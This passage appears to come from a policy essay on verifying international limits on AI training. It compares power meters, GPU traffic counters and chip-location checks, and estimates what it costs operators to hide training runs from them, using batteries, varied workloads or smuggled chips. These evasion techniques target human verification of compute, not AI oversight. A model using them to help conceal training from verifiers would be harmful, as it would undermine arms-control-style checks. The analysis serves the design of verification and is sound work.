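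Even the largest realistic penalty might not deter a state that expects the winner of an AI race to stay ahead permanently. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, compares AI monitoring with nuclear arms control and considers an agreement more plausible when neither side can count on a lasting lead. Both would then gain from knowing what the other was training, and neither would gain much from a secret training run. A state that expected to win would lose its advantage by warning its rival. Throughput measurements can't show whether a government believes a lead would last.

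### Several sensors and a single disguise

A verifier might hope that each added sensor raises the price of hiding. If defeating sensor A takes one disguise and defeating sensor B takes another, and the two don't interfere, the combined extra cost is

(1 + a)(1 + b) − 1

where a and b are the separate extra costs. With a = 93% and b = 39%, the operator pays 168%. But if the disguise for A also defeats B, the operator pays only 93%.

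Nobody has tested one disguise against every sensor. Kimpson and colleagues note that Gargiulo and Kulp did not test the cable probe against any disguise that varied the amount of work in each step. The two sets of costs therefore come from different disguises as well as different sensors, and multiplying them would give only a guess at the combined cost.

The table below combines results from earlier sections with what should follow from how each sensor works.

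| What the operator does | Counters | Power pattern at the facility | Energy total | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forges the counter readings | Defeated | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Stores energy between chips and meter | No effect | Can disappear | Slight rise | No effect |
| Varies the work in each step | Not tested | Up to 73% of windows hidden | Rises with the extra training | Rises with the extra training |
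| Exchanges gradients less often | At least 99.6% detected | Not tested | Little change | Much lower |
| Mixes training with customers' inference | Not tested | Not tested | More uncertainty | More traffic to hide in |

A facility power meter and a traffic counter look promising together. A battery can flatten the power draw, but it doesn't reduce the gradients that GPUs have to exchange. Exchanging them less often reduces the traffic, but each group of GPUs still trains in step and probably keeps its own regular pattern of activity. An independent power meter also helps if the counters are forged, because forging them doesn't change the real power draw.

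Measuring the power pattern and the energy total is a weaker combination. A battery can hide the pattern, and the energy total rules out little at a site with a lot of declared work. An operator with batteries and many customers could evade both checks while barely slowing training.

Even if overheads add up across sensors, the operator will choose the disguise with the lowest overhead for each. A rack-level energy store adds about 1.25% to the price of the rack, and sending fewer, compressed updates wastes roughly 3–11% of the computation in Rahman's simulator. If these figures held for a few large groups of GPUs at one site, evading both the facility meter and a simple traffic counter would add a combined overhead of about 4–12%, far less than the 93% for defeating the meter by varying the work.

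The most valuable improvement is therefore the one that rules out the lowest-overhead disguise that still works. Moving the power meter to the GPU side of the battery requires no new kind of sensor and might raise the overhead of hiding from a few percent to 93%. Adding a second meter on the grid side would not help.

The same reasoning applies to detection rates. If two sensors each miss 13% of hidden runs for unrelated reasons, only 1.7% of runs escape both, but the second sensor doesn't help if both miss the same runs. Responding when either sensor raises an alarm catches more runs but roughly doubles the false alarms. Responding only when both sensors raise an alarm nearly eliminates false alarms with unrelated causes, but it misses 24% of runs if the sensors' misses are also unrelated.

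### Alarms, inspections and quotas

The verifier would have to restart the facility test's running score regularly. During permitted work, each window multiplies the score by a geometric average of about 0.82, so after a day of such work the score would be below 10^-24. A hidden run that started the next morning would take far too long to raise it again.

Restarting the test every day gives each site a new chance of a false alarm. Kimpson and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 0.15% a day, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05–0.44%. At that rate, 100 sites would produce about 55 false alarms a year. If one of the sites started a hidden run each year, more than 98% of alarms would be false.

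In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many seismic alarms inspectors should be able to check on site. Daley recounts that seismometers could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. The two governments never agreed on a comprehensive test ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

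With seven visits a year, inspectors could check only about an eighth of the alarms in the example. The verifier could instead wait for stronger evidence by raising the alarm level from 1,000 to 10,000, which would reduce the expected false alarms to roughly four to six a year. An open run that scores higher than every simulated honest window would then trigger an alarm after three windows instead of two, a delay of five minutes. A disguised run would take longer to detect, though nobody has measured how much longer. The slowdown helps here, because the verifier has time to wait several days for stronger evidence when a run lasts 56 days.

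Raising the alarm threshold doesn't help with a permitted job that has the same rhythm as training. To check such a job, the verifier could start with the job records and a second sensor, then re-execute a random sample, and send inspectors only if the discrepancy remained.

Daley suggests a jointly run technical secretariat that would receive narrowly defined records, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when the two didn't match. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on the consequences, from more inspections to the loss of market access. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusing an inspection a violation in itself, so the verifier would not always have to prove that training took place. They also warn against letting one party control equipment that can both monitor chips and shut them down, and suggest requiring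 several parties to approve any enforcement.

### The secrets an operator gives up

Every check reveals something besides compliance. A meter fast enough to follow the training rhythm also shows when large runs start, stop and fail. Daley notes that a series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outage records could show how reliable a country's computing is. Even limited data might reveal when a new model is due if it is combined with satellite images, hiring and published research. The other side can also store the data and analyze it later with better AI.

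Daley mainly argues that attempts to solve this problem can make the others worse. A state that fears spying restricts what the verifier can collect. The remaining uncertainty gives opponents of the treaty a reason to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis of the same readings catches more violations but also extracts more secrets.

His proposed practical remedy is to design each check so that the inspected side can confirm what left the building and what happened to it. For a facility meter, a sealed on-site computer could analyze the readings and send out only the alarm score. The verifier would not receive the detailed power trace, which it might need to investigate an alarm, so the parties would have to agree on when to release it.

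They would also have to agree on how much risk to accept. In the nuclear talks, this dispute centered on cavity decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in a large underground space to weaken its seismic signal. The method could work, but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a ban emphasized the assumptions most favorable to a cheater, while supporters emphasized how hard the method would be to carry out.

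The 13% of simulated runs that escaped the facility meter could cause the same argument. Opponents could point to those runs, and supporters could point to the 87% that the meter caught on the first day.

### Chips that nobody monitors

An operator can avoid all these sensors by training on chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's AI computing. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

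The estimate combines two methods. Counting chips that left legitimate supply chains gives a median of about 530,000, and multiplying the number of sellers in China by their likely sales gives about 700,000. The main uncertainty is the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect, which Epoch AI assumes is between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%.

In the largest alleged case, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 141,000 H100 equivalents. If all of them had reached one buyer who could make them work together, they could have done 10^26 operations in about three weeks. Many known purchases were much smaller. One seller described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000.

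Smuggled chips limit what stricter monitoring can achieve. Epoch AI says they may resell for 1.5–2 times the manufacturer's price. An operator who uses the disguise with 93% overhead at a declared site needs 1.93 times the hardware to finish on time, so hiding there already costs about as much as buying smuggled chips. If better sensors raised that overhead to 300%, a state with access to smuggled chips would have little reason to use the disguise. The effective price of cheating is that of the cheaper option, after accounting for the risk of being caught.

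An evader using unmonitored chips must also hide their power use. At the rate per chip that Parshall calculates for a small cluster, 100,000 H100s would draw about 160 megawatts with cooling, which is hard to conceal in one place. Splitting them into groups of 16 would require 6,250 sites. Strict monitoring of declared sites adds more to the cost of evasion at 10^26 operations than at 10^25, where a hidden run across many small sites is still cheap in Rahman's simulator. A company in a country without chip restrictions also avoids a smuggler's mark-up unless someone tracks chip sales.

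Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the gray market is growing faster than the agencies meant to control it, and that operators will get around any single point of control.

### Location checks and the search for undeclared sites

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Only a few companies make advanced chips, while distributed training can spread one training run across many ordinary buildings. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none are removed. New chips could also report their location.

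The most practical automatic method of checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. A signal travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so an answer after one millisecond puts the chip within about 100 kilometers of the server. Delays can make a chip seem farther away but never closer. The owner can defeat the check by extracting the chip's private key and using it to answer from somewhere else.

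In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University describes a comparison of five kinds of location check, from mailed-in chips to satellite positioning. Only physical inspections and timed signals were accurate, verifiable, secure and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, timed signals always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections, although Feldgoise recommends inspections for following up suspicious results. He expects the added expense to deter some smugglers but calls the amount "unknowable".

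A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A verifier would need customer records or one of the workload sensors to tell the difference.

Trade and inventory records can reveal missing chips without any new hardware. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Investigators can also compare purchases with installed equipment. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA counted equipment equivalent to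 only about 86,000 at its sites.

Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, trade data and company data to identify likely smuggling routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Someone has to investigate such leads, but BIS, the responsible US agency, has extremely constrained resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

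### How current proposals treat evasion

Baker and colleagues intend their six layers of checks to overlap, so that an operator who defeats one still faces the others. Until the technical layers can resist a determined state, verification would have to rely more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. These methods are available sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

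Scher and Thiergart likewise think that more access can often make up for immature technology. For example, a verifier that can't trust a power classifier can ask to inspect the code. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues more optimistically that inspectors working alongside staff could make a secret run extremely difficult. That may be true inside a declared laboratory, but inspectors can't question staff at a site they don't know about.

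The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a US defense think tank, rejects the comparison with counting weapons. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology, and the United States and China as competing over industrial inputs such as chips, talent and energy. On this view, a limit on training runs would miss much of what each side is competing for, even if nobody cheated.

Most government action in 2026 concerned the location of chips rather than what they compute. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the options include inspections, company statements and timed signals. A semiconductor trade group called the requirements potentially infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor,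 said NVIDIA's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them.

These options differ greatly in how easily an owner could evade them. A company's own statement is very easy to falsify. Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits, without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could bring the chips back for the count. The bill would also give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. In early December, Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott signaled support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

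Talks between the United States and China have not covered monitoring each other's AI training. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American proposal left out chip export controls. A week later, the two countries agreed to set up an incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). An incident channel carries only what each government chooses to report. In October, President Trump rejected calls for joint work on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six US technology companies, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026).

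Researchers have gone further than the governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and call for research on tools that both countries could trust. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed analog sensors, re-execution and related methods at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

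Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for testing verification methods before a treaty exists. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is changing too quickly for such a long process and proposes short, repeated exercises, which countries could begin separately or unofficially. Each would measure what a system detects, what it leaks and how soon it gives warning. An exercise could also test one disguised training job against counters, power meters and network taps at the same time, which would show how far the costs of evading each one add up.
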